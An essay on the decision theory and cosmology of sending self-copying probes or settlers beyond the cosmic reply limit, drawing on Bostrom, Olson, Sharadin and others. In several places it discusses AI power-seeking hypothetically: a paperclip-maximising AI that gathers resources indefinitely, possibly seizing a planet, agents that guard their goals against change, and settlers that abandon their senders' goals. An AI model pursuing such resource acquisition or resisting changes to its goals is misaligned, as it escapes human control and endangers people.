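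Settlers in an isolated galaxy could still harm each other. Neighbouring settlements would remain in touch, and the galaxy could have terrible wars or a cruel government that nobody outside would ever know about. Torres also worries that someone might run vast simulations full of suffering minds. Ćirković replies that this ignores the good that other simulations could do. That is a fair criticism of a one-sided list, but it doesn't show whether good or bad simulations would be more common.

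Ćirković also asks what would happen to these galaxies if humans stayed away. Another civilisation might settle them and treat its inhabitants better or worse than humans would. Any animals already living on their planets will go on suffering whether or not anybody comes. The values of g and b should therefore be measured against what would happen without humans, when the galaxy might not be empty.

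The decision also depends on how much weight the agent gives suffering. Gottlieb describes a thought experiment in which Althaus asks how many people would have to live in a utopia before you would choose to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers 100,000 gives one life of extreme suffering the same weight as a thousand happy lives. If good and bad settlements were the same size, that person should launch only if a good one were more than a thousand times as likely as a bad one. If no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering, even a small chance of such suffering might rule out a launch.

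Several writers who give extra weight to suffering are pessimistic about space settlement or urge caution. Kovic (2021) argues that some of its risks could cause harm orders of magnitude greater than all the good humanity might achieve. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik argues that settlement would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets. Caleb Peppiatt, author of *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), thinks we should not begin any effectively irreversible settlement, such as launching self-copying probes, until someone has demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering it could cause. Sending a probe beyond the reply limit would be especially hard to undo.

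An aggregative agent can accept all these concerns without changing its goal, since they are about the sizes of p, q, g and b. But nobody knows those sizes. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* criticises Torres for stringing together unlikely possibilities until they lead to a catastrophe, and asks how plausible a scenario has to be before it should affect what we do. Advocates of settlement should face the same question. A case for settlement that depends on a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of paradise is no better than a case against it that depends on an equally small chance of hell. The case for settlement is much stronger if evidence, perhaps from nearby settlements, shows that good outcomes are considerably more likely than bad ones.

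### Can it matter if nobody at home ever knows?

Some people find it odd to care about a settlement that will never affect anything they observe. They might mean that it doesn't really exist, that it does them no good, or that it isn't good at all.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) is about whether things still exist once we can no longer observe them. Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into one of the great voids between superclusters, where the expansion of the universe will eventually put it permanently beyond his reach. If it then vanished, that would break the conservation of energy and most other laws of physics, and its existence would have to depend on whether he could still check.

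Yudkowsky argues that a theory's simplicity depends on its laws rather than the number of objects in it, so believing only in things that one can observe isn't simpler. In the formal versions of Occam's razor that he uses, a theory is simpler if it takes less code to write down. A billion more galaxies that obey the same laws need hardly any more code, but a rule that deletes things once they are out of reach requires extra code. He therefore separates the "implied invisible", which follows from laws that we have good evidence for, from the "additional invisible", which does not. The light's continued existence is implied, while a claim that it hit a speck of dust on the way would be an addition.

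Yudkowsky then considers a spaceship that founds a colony too far away ever to send a message back. He asks whether it would be worth the effort for the sake of the people who would live there, or whether we think the ship will blink out of existence on the way. The same laws that predict its flight while we can track it also predict its flight afterwards. They don't guarantee success, which is why the launch rule includes p, but the chance of success doesn't drop to zero when the ship crosses the reply limit.

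One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that existence is a relationship between things, so the light stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer affect him. Another commenter imagined a sealed box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside could ever observe the victim, yet most people would think it terrible to build the box.

The example suggests that the idea that existence is relative has little bearing on what we should do, though it does not refute the idea. The victim exists relative to the victim, and settlers in a distant galaxy can likewise observe their own lives. An agent that counts happiness wherever it occurs has no reason to require that the happiness also exist relative to the agent.

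Whether the settlement is good for the people who launched it depends on what makes a life go well. If only experiences matter, success can't benefit anyone who stays home. They may enjoy believing it succeeded, but they would enjoy that belief just as much if the ship had been destroyed. If a life goes better whenever the person gets what they want, success can benefit the people who wanted it even if they never find out.

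In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger once, coming to want her life to go well, and never hearing of her again. He found it hard to believe that her later success would make his own life go better. He considered a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life, so that the stranger's success does nothing for him. But he also imagined a parent in exile whose children's lives go badly, partly because of how the parent raised them. The parent never finds out, yet has failed in one of their main aims in life.

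On the narrower theory, someone who had spent their life preparing a settlement could be better off if it flourished, even if they never knew, but someone who had merely hoped it would go well would not be. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, but an aggregative agent can decide whether to launch without resolving that disagreement, because its goal is not limited to its own well-being. People who give money anonymously to strangers also act for reasons beyond their own benefit.

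Olson compares the settlers to great-great-grandchildren. Their ancestors will be dead, whereas a civilisation might survive for trillions of years after its ships had crossed the reply limit without ever hearing from the settlers. It is hard to see why that difference should make the settlers' lives matter less. If people have reason to care about descendants who will live after they die, a civilisation should also have reason to care about settlers who are too far away to reply.

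The strongest reason to deny that the settlement would be good comes from the strict person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's explanation that if a woman had never lived, there would have been "no her for it to be worse for". On this view, creating billions of happy people is not an improvement, whether they live in distant galaxies or on Earth, so the objection does not depend on whether the agent can observe them. Some people who hold such views still think it bad to create a miserable life. For them, settling new galaxies with new people could make things worse but could not, in itself, make them better.

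Gottlieb rejects the strict view because it cannot explain a simple comparison. In one possible future, ten people suffer from severe nausea. In another, there are ten different people, and only five of them suffer from it. The second future seems better, although it is not better for any particular person. He adds that a moderate view, on which new happy lives count for something but less than improvements to existing ones, would still give the distant future enormous value. With launch costs this low, the aggregative case would hold even with a steep discount on new lives.

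A person-affecting utilitarian could still support a launch if it carried people who were already alive, or copies of their minds that counted as the same people. Bostrom argues that such a utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive now will benefit from settling space only if they live long enough. To benefit from the no-reply region, they would also have to travel there, since none of its benefits can ever come back.

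### Values that require contact

Even an agent that cares about the whole universe has good reason to stop at or before the reply limit if what it values requires contact. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish shared knowledge, which requires contact, from happiness and beauty, which don't. If only shared knowledge counts, settlers beyond the limit might be brilliant and happy, but g would still be close to zero.

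How far such an agent should expand depends on how much contact its goal requires. If home only needs to learn that a settlement exists, every galaxy inside the reply limit could count. That is about an eighth of the galaxies that craft travelling at close to the speed of light could reach. If home must also be able to answer, the share falls to about one twenty-seventh. If the conversation has to continue indefinitely, only the Local Group qualifies.

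On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, craft travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach roughly 70,000 times as much matter as a single supercluster contains. An agent that valued only lasting contact with home would have no direct use for most of that matter. Even if it claimed to care about the whole universe, it would settle distant space in much the same way as an agent with a local goal.

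However, a goal can require contact without requiring contact with home. Friendship requires communication, but two friends in a distant galaxy can communicate with each other. The same is true of the members of a scientific community or a culture. Gravity would hold a distant group of galaxies together as it does ours, so the inhabitants could keep sharing what they knew. If every such community counts, the agent should add up their value and settle distant galaxies. The reply limit is decisive only if the goal requires everyone to belong to one continuous community.

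A civilisation may not know which of these goals it ought to have. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it could hedge, especially if it must decide early and can't renegotiate once expansion is under way. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that isolated lives have their full value and a 90% chance that they have none. That divides the expected value of a successful settlement by ten, which makes almost no difference when the break-even chance is so low. The hedge fails if the civilisation also thinks isolation could make a settlement actively bad, for example because nobody could ever rescue the settlers. It would then have to weigh that possible harm against the possible good.

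## Would an agent that cares only about its home region send anything beyond the reply limit?

Under the standard cosmology, an agent that cares only about its home region would send nothing beyond the reply limit, because a settlement there could never help that region and even the few resources used for the launch would be wasted. Within the limit, even an agent that cares only about one planet may have good reason to settle two billion other galaxies, because it could use their resources to help the planet. The answer could change if the standard cosmology is wrong. Settlers could also expand past the limit without the agent wanting them to, if they come to care about their own new homes instead.

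### Why it would leave home at all

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about some small volume of space, such as its home planet, would still gather resources from far away. It could use them to build computers that worked out better ways of using what it had at home, and to build ever stronger defences around the planet. Each addition would probably help less than the one before, but self-copying probes would also make each addition easier to get, so Bostrom thinks the process might continue indefinitely. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same argument in nearly the same words.

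Suppose that ten billion people live on the home planet and that their society could last a trillion years, for a total of 10²² years of life. If outside resources cut the chance of losing all this by one in a billion, they would be worth 10¹³ years of life. At 0.9c, about two billion galaxies lie within the reply limit. On the earlier estimate, launching a hundred craft to a galaxy means giving up about one year of life, so settling all of them would mean giving up two billion years of life, or one five-thousandth of the gain.

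An impatient agent might not bother to settle distant space. Light sent home from a new settlement 5.5 billion light years away would arrive about 19 billion years after the craft left, even if the craft travelled at close to the speed of light. At a discount rate of one part in a billion per year, that wait shrinks the benefit by a factor of more than 100 million. Bostrom answers a similar worry in a footnote by pointing out that discounting applies to the resources used in future launches as well as to their benefits. This works if settlers at the frontier supply the next launch with resources they would otherwise have sent home, but not if home supplies everything at the start. In the first case, home would have waited about as long for those resources as for the benefits of the launch.

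The philosopher Sharadin makes a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument requires that gathering vast resources "promotes" almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Sharadin rejects the natural definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, because it fails when doing nothing is the best option. Suppose a job applicant will get the job unless he follows up on his application. By that definition, doing nothing wouldn't promote his goal of getting the job, even though it is the best thing he can do.

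Gathering extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than gathering none, but an agent will rarely face only those two options. Sharadin rejects the worrying claim, that extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than moderate ones. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

That example works because buying gum is quick and easy. Keeping a planet safe for a trillion years is much harder, and no amount of preparation would make success certain. Bostrom also claims only that his argument covers a wide range of goals, which allows for exceptions. He says even an agent that wanted 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking its work, as long as it had nothing better to do with them.

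Sharadin replies that having vast resources may help with an open-ended goal, but trying to get them does not, because the attempt is harder and can fail in its own ways, some possibly devastating. For an agent that cares only about home, the most obvious failure is that a settlement stops serving home and threatens it. That risk matters far more than the energy needed for a launch. Sharadin also suspects that any reasons to gather extreme resources are very weak. A weak reason is enough to justify a launch that uses almost no resources, but not if the settlers might turn on the people who sent them. Bostrom's argument therefore holds for a long-lasting local goal only if the settlers would remove more danger than they would create.

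### Where the returns stop

Bostrom expects settlement to continue until the expansion of the universe makes it physically impossible to acquire anything more. Olson quotes this argument from Bostrom's book and replies that, for an agent that cares only about its home region, the returns would drop to "exactly zero" beyond the reply limit. If its craft travel at close to the speed of light, up to seven-eighths of the territory it could reach would be worthless to it.

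The launch test gives the same result, since g is zero beyond the reply limit for a local goal of any shape. Sharadin's comparison also supports Olson here, because an agent that settles galaxies inside the limit is no more likely to achieve a local goal if it also settles galaxies beyond it.

Olson's reply does not conflict with Bostrom's argument about settlement inside the limit. Settlers there could send back discoveries, energy or materials, and an agent with a local goal would want them. They disagree only about where the agent would stop, and this matters less for slow craft because, at a tenth of the speed of light, three-quarters of the galaxies the agent could settle are inside the limit.

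Olson's zero is the value of the settlement itself, but a launch might still benefit the home region in other ways. People there might enjoy watching the craft leave. The craft could report what it saw until it crossed the reply limit, or permanently carry away something dangerous. Another agent might pay the home region to launch it. None of these benefits requires a successful settlement, and except perhaps for the payment, the home region could usually get them in some other way with fewer resources.

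Having no use for distant galaxies is also different from wanting to leave them untouched. An agent that wants them untouched cares about what happens there, so its goal isn't local. It might even spend resources to stop others from settling them, which an agent with a purely local goal would not do.

### What could come back

The easiest thing to send home is information. A galaxy full of computers could work on a problem that mattered at home and send back only the answer. But settlers would first have to build the computers and a transmitter. Olson's travel budget can include this delay if we add S, the comoving distance that light could cover while they build. The greatest distance from which a first message could then reach home is

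R = v(Rmax − S) / (1 + v).

If the craft travel at close to the speed of light, a billion years of construction near the limit would move the limit in only from 8.3 to about 8.1 billion light years. Space would already have stretched to about twice its present size, so the delay would take only about half a billion light years off the total distance available for the trip out and the reply. A million years of construction would move the limit in by only about a quarter of a million light years. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) includes a similar delay between a probe's arrival in a galaxy and visible changes to the matter there.

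Energy is harder to send. The expansion of space stretches light as it travels, and light loses half its energy when its wavelength doubles. The table applies Olson's cosmology to settlers who arrive at close to the speed of light and immediately start beaming energy home at a steady rate. It assumes that home can catch the whole beam, which would require an enormous collector. The last column compares the total energy home would ever receive with the rate at which the settlers send it.

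| Distance (billion light years) | Share of the first energy sent that arrives | Time during which settlers can send | Total received, in years of settlers' output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93% | 48 billion years | 31 billion |
| 3 | 77% | 26 billion years | 13 billion |
| 5.5 | 50% | 12 billion years | 3.4 billion |
| 7 | 27% | 5.5 billion years | 800 million |
| 8 | 7% | 1.3 billion years | 40 million |

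Even 40 million years of a galaxy's output would provide many times the energy used for the launch, so an agent with a local goal should be willing to go almost to the limit. Settlers sending answers could do even better, because stretching a message doesn't change its content. At 8 billion light years, they could compute for more than a billion years before sending their last useful result.

Most of a distant galaxy's starlight would still never reach home, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and settlers 5.5 billion light years away have only 12 billion years in which to send anything. An agent that cared only about home would therefore want the settlers to use up their fuel quickly. In his 2014 paper, Olson imagines feeding matter into microscopic black holes, which would turn it into radiation much faster than natural processes do. He admits his estimates of how fast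 and how completely a civilisation could do this are effectively guesses.

An agent that valued happy lives everywhere would have less reason to send energy home, because settlers could use it where they were without losing any on the way. Two civilisations might therefore settle the same galaxy with the same kind of craft, but one might send the stars' energy home while the other used it there.

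### Bringing back matter and stars

Olson gives no limit for cargo, but one follows from his budget equation. If matter comes home at the same speed as the outward craft, each leg of the trip uses R/v of the budget, so

R/v + R/v = Rmax, and so R = v·Rmax / 2.

Matter could return from at most half the distance the craft could reach, so the region it could return from is always one-eighth of the reachable volume, whatever the speed. At half the speed of light, cargo could come home from 4.2 billion light years away, and messages from 5.5 billion. Close to the speed of light, the two limits are almost the same.

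Heavy cargo would probably have to travel more slowly than a small probe. If it returned at speed u, the limit would be Rmax·uv/(u + v). With probes travelling out at v = 0.9c and cargo returning at u = 0.1c, the limit is only about 1.5 billion light years, and that region contains a thousandth of the galaxies the probes could settle.

In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) considers moving whole stars. A civilisation would surround each star with collectors (a Dyson sphere) and use the star's own energy to push it towards home before the expansion of space carried it out of reach. Once a star joined the Local Group, gravity would hold it there. If all the energy in the Sun's light could go into moving the Sun, it would reach about 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Reflecting the light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation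 would have to throw some of the star's mass out behind it. Hooper does not work out the engineering.

The best stars to collect have between 20% and 100% of the Sun's mass. Heavier stars would often burn out on the way, and many lighter ones would be too faint to build up enough speed. Hooper finds that a civilisation could collect suitable stars from about 160 million light years away at a top speed of 10% of the speed of light, and from about 65 million light years away at 1%. He estimates that collecting stars at the higher speed would make the Local Group several thousand times brighter 30 billion years from now than it would otherwise be.

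This would be an enormous gain for home, but it would draw on only a small part of the region that could stay in touch with home. For craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the reply limit is about 1.5 billion light years away and encloses roughly 800 times as much space as Hooper's collecting region. Hooper also assumes that the collectors waste nothing and, for his main results, that they reach every star at the start of its life.

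There is also a limit to how much the home region could hold. Suppose an agent tried to bring home every star from the 2.5 billion galaxies within 8.3 billion light years. If each galaxy had ten billion stars as heavy as the Sun, packing them all into a ball less than about 8 million light years in radius would create a black hole. The whole Local Group would fit inside a ball that size. Sending energy instead of matter wouldn't avoid the problem if the agent stored it all at home, because energy also has gravity. The agent would have to leave most of these resources at distant outposts, which would send only what the agent could use at home.

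### Could settlers out there protect home?

A rival civilisation might seem to give the agent a reason to go further. If settlers just beyond the reply limit could stop a fleet on its way to attack home, their settlement would affect home, and its value wouldn't be zero.

Settlers beyond the reply limit couldn't stop any fleet that could still reach home. A fleet that passed the settlement after they arrived would be no faster than a message they sent at the same moment, and no such message can ever reach home, so the fleet couldn't either. A fleet that passed earlier might reach home, but the settlers would have arrived too late to stop it. They also couldn't defend outposts inside the limit in time to help home, because nothing they do after arriving can affect home.

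An attack can start from beyond the reply limit, though. A fleet that left a galaxy 14 billion light years away today, at close to the speed of light, could eventually reach us. If our craft set out today at a similar speed, they would meet it 7 billion light years from home, which is inside the limit. Whatever the speeds, the last place where our craft could stop such a fleet is inside the limit, so a local agent should put its defences there.

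Outposts could also warn the home region of an approaching fleet. If a fleet travelling at 0.9c passed an outpost a billion light years from home, a message from the outpost would reach home at least 110 million years before the fleet. At 0.99c, the warning would come at least 10 million years ahead.

Rivals might want territory without wanting to attack anyone. Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) studies two expanding civilisations that do not wish to share resources or fight over them. The boundary between the civilisations is a hyperboloid, a curved surface whose position depends on their speeds, their starting times and the distance between them.

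If the agent and a rival set out at the same time and travel at the same speed, the boundary between them is a flat plane halfway between their homes. With a rival 10 billion light years away, the boundary would be 5 billion light years from home, so the rival would take some galaxies that could have helped home. The agent would lose more of them if it started late, so an agent with a local goal would have reason to hurry. With a rival 20 billion light years away, the boundary would be 10 billion light years from home. That is beyond the reply limit even for travel at close to the speed of light, so the agent would lose nothing by leaving the galaxies past the boundary to the rival.

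In his 2014 paper, Olson assumes that nobody can retake a region once a civilisation has made full use of it, because by then every expanding civilisation has reached the limits of technology. Early settlement inside the reply limit would then be a lasting defence. Bostrom is more cautious, saying that we don't fully understand how the possibility of powerful rivals would change a superintelligence's reasons for expanding. For example, rivals might attack an expanding neighbour they would otherwise have ignored. That could give a local agent a reason to stop well short of the reply limit, but not to go past it.

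### If the limit is in the wrong place

The return from galaxies beyond the reply limit is exactly zero only if dark energy behaves as the standard cosmology says. The DESI results leave a real possibility that dark energy is weakening, in which case the limit might be further away or might not exist. So the agent should give some probability to a return even from galaxies that are probably beyond the limit.

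That probability need not be large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a distant galaxy could send something home, and a 1% chance that a mission there would succeed. If home received the equivalent of a billionth of one year's output from ten billion stars, it could support 10¹¹ years of life. Multiplying by both probabilities gives an expected gain of ten million years of life, while the launch would use resources that could support about one year. Launching would be much better than never launching, as long as the settlers posed no serious danger to home.

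Sending something beyond the apparent reply limit now might still be worse than waiting. In a universe with no reply limit, light can eventually reach every galaxy, and so can a patient civilisation. It could study dark energy for a billion years and still reach any galaxy afterwards, though some stars would have burned out in the meantime. Galaxies become permanently unreachable only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and in that case most of the galaxies that seem to be beyond the limit really are useless to the home region.

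The exceptions are galaxies just outside the standard limit. If w stayed at −0.9, the reply limit for craft travelling at close to the speed of light would be about 9.8 billion light years, up from 8.3 billion. Some of the galaxies in between could benefit the home region only if craft left for them soon. But waiting a million years would lose very few of them, so an agent with a local goal should normally try to learn more before launching.

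This advice assumes that waiting would answer the question. Measurements of how dark energy has behaved so far can't guarantee how it will behave in a hundred billion years. Once further research stops changing the odds, an agent should launch if the expected return is worth the resources used. It should also wait less if a rival might claim the galaxies first.

Even if distant resources could reach home, they might not be worth much there. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's argument that, in a universe whose expansion slows but never stops, living things could hibernate for longer and longer periods and carry out infinitely many calculations with a finite amount of energy. If so, home might need few imports in such a universe, even though they could keep arriving. But Starkman disputes Dyson's assumptions and believes that life is ultimately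 doomed even there.

### "Home" and "here"

So far the settlers have had the same goal as the agent that sent them. For this to hold, the goal must be about a fixed place, such as "protect the Earth". Settlers told to "protect this planet" would protect whichever planet they landed on.

For an agent that cares only about home, the value of distant settlers depends heavily on what those settlers care about. Settlers a billion light years away who cared about Earth could send it 31 billion years' worth of their galaxy's output. Settlers who cared only about their own planet might keep everything, or trade only if Earth had something to offer.

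Bostrom argues that almost any agent has reason to stop its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This gives the launching agent a reason to build settlers whose concern for Earth will last. He also mentions exceptions. For example, an agent may have reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of memory to store and is very unlikely to affect any decision. A settler that wanted both to help Earth and to look after its own planet could have reason to delete the goal of helping Earth once it had lost all contact with Earth, because this would save some memory without changing anything the settler did.

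If the settlers still cared only about Earth, expansion should stop at the reply limit, because launching further could not benefit Earth. But Olson points out that this requires values to stay closely aligned over cosmic distances and times. If settlers had a 0.1% chance of abandoning the goal at each hop of 100 million light years, about 8% of settlements at the edge of an 8.3-billion-light-year region would no longer be working for Earth. The outermost 100 million light years of that region contain roughly 90 million galaxies, and expansion could continue past the limit if even one group of settlers there wanted it to.

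As Olson notes, expansion could then continue as a chain, with the settlers of each galaxy finding their own reasons to settle the nearest empty one. Those reasons could vary from galaxy to galaxy, and they could be strong. Two galaxies 10 million light years apart near the edge of Earth's reply limit could still exchange more than 800 messages, even though neither could ever send one to Earth.

Such a chain could pass the limit even if every settlement in it was as self-centred as the agent that started it. Suppose craft travel at close to the speed of light, and each settlement expands only as far as its own reply limit. Earth's settlers stop 8.3 billion light years away, when half of the original travel budget is left. Settlers at that edge who care about their own region can go half as far again, to about 12.5 billion light years from Earth. The next group can reach 14.5 billion, and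 the one after that 15.6 billion. The distances add up as

8.3 + 4.15 + 2.08 + 1.04 + … = 16.6 billion light years.

That is the edge of the reachable region. After five stages, the chain would have covered about 91% of the region's volume, even though each group had settled only places that could send a message back to it. At any lower speed v, the steps likewise add up to v·Rmax, the farthest distance anyone could settle.

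A local agent on Earth would have no reason to start the later stages of this chain. It would also have no reason to use resources to prevent them, since settlers who arrived beyond its reply limit could never harm it. It would worry instead about settlers inside the limit who had stopped working for Earth and could still come back.

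## Does being satisfied with enough stop an agent from expanding?

Being satisfied with enough does not by itself stop an agent from expanding. An agent that accepts any good-enough outcome may stay at home, but settling every galaxy within range would also be good enough. An agent whose goal has a threshold may keep expanding to make sure it reaches it. Such an agent stops only if expansion has some downside for it, though even a tiny downside can be enough. Before it stops, it may value settlements that are out of contact more than those it can communicate with.

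### A rule that allows stopping

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing because people usually can't work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he describes people who simplify their picture of a situation enough to handle the calculations. They set an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a car might ask for the usual price, take the first offer that matches it, and ask for less after a month without a buyer. Simon thought the level could also rise if good options were easy to find.

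Suppose a civilisation values every settled galaxy equally and aspires to a million of them. The first plan it considers might be to send a million craft, each with orders to found one settlement and launch nothing further, or it might be to release one self-copying probe with no orders to stop. Both plans would meet its goal, so it would accept whichever it considered first. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* about an AI that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success. The first plan it thinks of may be to make success as likely as possible, and it would then have no reason to look for a more modest one. If easy success raises the aspiration level, a civilisation that gets its million galaxies may next want a billion.

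Simon's reason for satisficing also gets weaker as computing power becomes more plentiful. If an agent stops searching only because the search uses too many resources, it is in effect maximising, with those resources taken into account. A civilisation that could put a star's energy output into planning would search for much longer.

In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote applied satisficing to ethics. He argued that it can be reasonable to choose less than the best even when you know what the best is and could easily have it. One of his examples is turning down a free snack that you would enjoy, because you are fine as you are.

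Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, separates two meanings of "good enough". An outcome can be above some absolute level, or it can be reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. A civilisation with an absolute level of one galaxy can stay at home. But if the standard is relative, and "reasonably close" means at least half of the best, a civilisation that travels at 0.9c must settle everything out to about 11.9 billion light years, well past its reply limit of 7.9 billion. At close to the speed of light, it would have to settle past its reply limit to meet any standard above one-eighth of the best.

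Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing views permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose ten settlements will flourish if the agent does nothing, and its absolute standard for a good-enough outcome is one flourishing settlement. It could send a signal that ruins nine of them, gain nothing, and still meet that standard. If the standard were instead half the best possible outcome, it could ruin five.

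Some defenders of satisficing reply that an agent may do less than the best only when the best would demand too great a sacrifice. That rules out the pointless sabotage, but it also removes most of the justification for staying home, since a launch might require giving up only about one year of life. The agent would need some other reason to stay, such as a fear that the settlement would turn out badly. Bradley's objection is about whether satisficing is a good moral standard, but an agent could satisfice even if it isn't. Whether that agent expanded would depend on which acceptable plan it found first.

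### Making sure of a million paperclips

A maximiser with a threshold goal may not stop either. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after making the millionth, it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, or its memories of making the paperclips may be false. Its score is 1 if there are a million paperclips and 0 if there aren't, so its expected score is the probability of success. Any check that might find an error in time to fix it raises that probability, and so does any defence against theft or rust. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the same argument for an AI that wants only ten.

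Suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000 after the first count, and each recount by a new method makes it ten times smaller. After 20 recounts the chance is 1 in 10²³, and another recount would still lower it slightly. If the AI has no other use for its resources, it gives up nothing by continuing, even if that means using distant galaxies.

This argument assumes that the extra checking is safe. Taking over a planet to build counting machines might provoke people into destroying the paperclips. After thousands of recounts, even a very unlikely revolt would be a greater danger than a miscount. Settling an empty galaxy would probably provoke fewer people than seizing the Earth, so the threat of revolt is a weaker reason against distant expansion, though settlers might still revolt against the AI that sent them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the broader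 argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for many goals.

A deadline can make further checking pointless. If the AI needs a million paperclips at noon tomorrow, nothing it does after noon can change whether it succeeded, and no spacecraft could reach another galaxy by then. An instruction to make them "as soon as possible" is less safe, because the AI could make the paperclips quickly and then keep checking them forever. For a civilisation that wants to last until the stars burn out, the deadline is trillions of years away, which leaves time for distant settlement to help.

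A penalty term works more directly. Suppose the AI's score is its chance of success minus one billionth for each recount. In the example above, the sixth recount reduces the chance of error by nine billionths, so the AI does it. The seventh would reduce it by less than one billionth, so the AI stops at six.

An AI whose only goal is a million paperclips loses no score by using up a galaxy. Using resources would lower its score only if it had a second goal that competed for them, or if its designers built a penalty for resource use into its goal. The effect of that penalty would depend on which resources the designers counted. A penalty for the energy used at launch would hardly discourage the AI from sending a self-copying probe, because one successful probe could lead to billions of settlements. Penalizing everything the settlers later used would discourage it much more.

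An agent with a preference for low impact tries to limit how much it changes the world, rather than how many resources it uses. It should be especially wary of self-copying probes, since few actions could change so much for so little energy. If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping its orders and settling all 15 billion galaxies within range at 0.9c, its expected impact is 15,000 galaxies. But the preference has to cover changes everywhere, because an agent that cares only about changes near home can send probes beyond the reply limit without penalty. The designers must also choose a baseline for measuring impact, because stopping another civilisation from settling those galaxies could itself count as an enormous impact.

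### Why isolation can be worth more than contact

An agent with a global threshold might want at least one settlement, anywhere, to survive until the stars burn out, and assume that nobody else's survival will meet that threshold for it.

Suppose it already has ten settlements in contact with each other. Each has a 1/2 chance of failing for its own local reasons, independently of the others. There is also a 1% chance of a disaster that spreads by contact and destroys them all. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. The chance that all ten fail is

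0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%.

The table shows what happens as the agent adds settlements. An isolated settlement also has a 1/2 chance of failing, but the spreading disaster can't reach it.

| Settlements | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- |
| Ten in contact | 1.1% |
| Twenty in contact | 1.0% |
| Ten in contact and one isolated | 0.55% |
| Ten in contact and ten isolated | 0.001% |

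No number of additional connected settlements can reduce the risk below the 1% chance of the spreading disaster. A single isolated settlement cuts the total risk in half. Even if isolation made survival harder, one isolated settlement would still be better than ten more connected ones, as long as it had at least a 9% chance of surviving.

This agent therefore prefers to settle beyond the reply limit, because a disaster that leaves home after the settlers arrive there can never reach them, just as a message can't. An aggregative agent doesn't prefer isolation, but it may accept it in order to settle more galaxies.

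The isolated settlements must also be out of reach of each other. If craft travel at close to the speed of light, two settlements 12 billion light years from home are cut off from each other when they are more than 4.6 billion light years apart, because that is the farthest a craft could still travel after getting there. More than fifty settlements would fit at that distance from home with that spacing. At 16 billion light years from home, a gap of 600 million light years is enough, so roughly ten thousand would fit.

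### Disasters that could spread through a galaxy

The 1% in this example represents a threat that connected settlements could not survive, however many there were. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists ten candidates, some very speculative. They include self-copying machines built to hunt down life, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact), and vacuum decay (the light-speed collapse of empty space that Torres also mentions). JordanStone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible and would certainly destroy a galactic civilisation, and that self-copying machines are certainly possible and have a 75% chance of being able to destroy one.

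Spreading out protects a civilisation from asteroids and supernovae, but it creates more places where someone could start a disaster of this kind. Suppose 100 billion star systems each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting one. The risk for the whole galaxy is then nearly 10% per century, and a disaster is more likely than not within about 700 years. JordanStone concludes that, given enough time, such a disaster is practically certain, and that interstellar travel should wait until someone has worked out how to govern a galaxy.

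Ord models the trade-off in a comment on the post. Each planet's civilisation has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every civilisation. Survivors can resettle lost planets unless every planet fails in the same century. The risk of losing every civilisation is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest, at roughly seven in a million, with about six planets. Beyond that, each additional planet adds more risk than it removes by serving as a backup, and with a million planets the risk per century is about 63%. Ord calls the model overly simple and the numbers arbitrary.

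Other commenters doubted that the danger was so great. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it was possible in principle, and that the same survey gave a much lower chance that technology could trigger it. JordanStone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden disagreed, giving the example of a 10¹⁰⁰-kilogram black hole, which physicists can describe but nobody could build because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

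Finnveden also suspects that defenders would have the advantage in space, because a distant attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. Buck, another commenter, expected settlers to travel with AI monitors that would stop them from doing anything so dangerous. JordanStone later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

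Finnveden's point about physics matters most for the claim that disaster is practically certain. If vacuum decay is impossible, recklessness in a trillion star systems can't cause it, however long it continues. The cumulative argument works only if at least one such disaster is possible and nobody can reliably prevent or contain it. A threshold agent doesn't need to know whether these conditions hold before founding isolated settlements as insurance, because even a 1% chance that everything in contact will fail makes them valuable.

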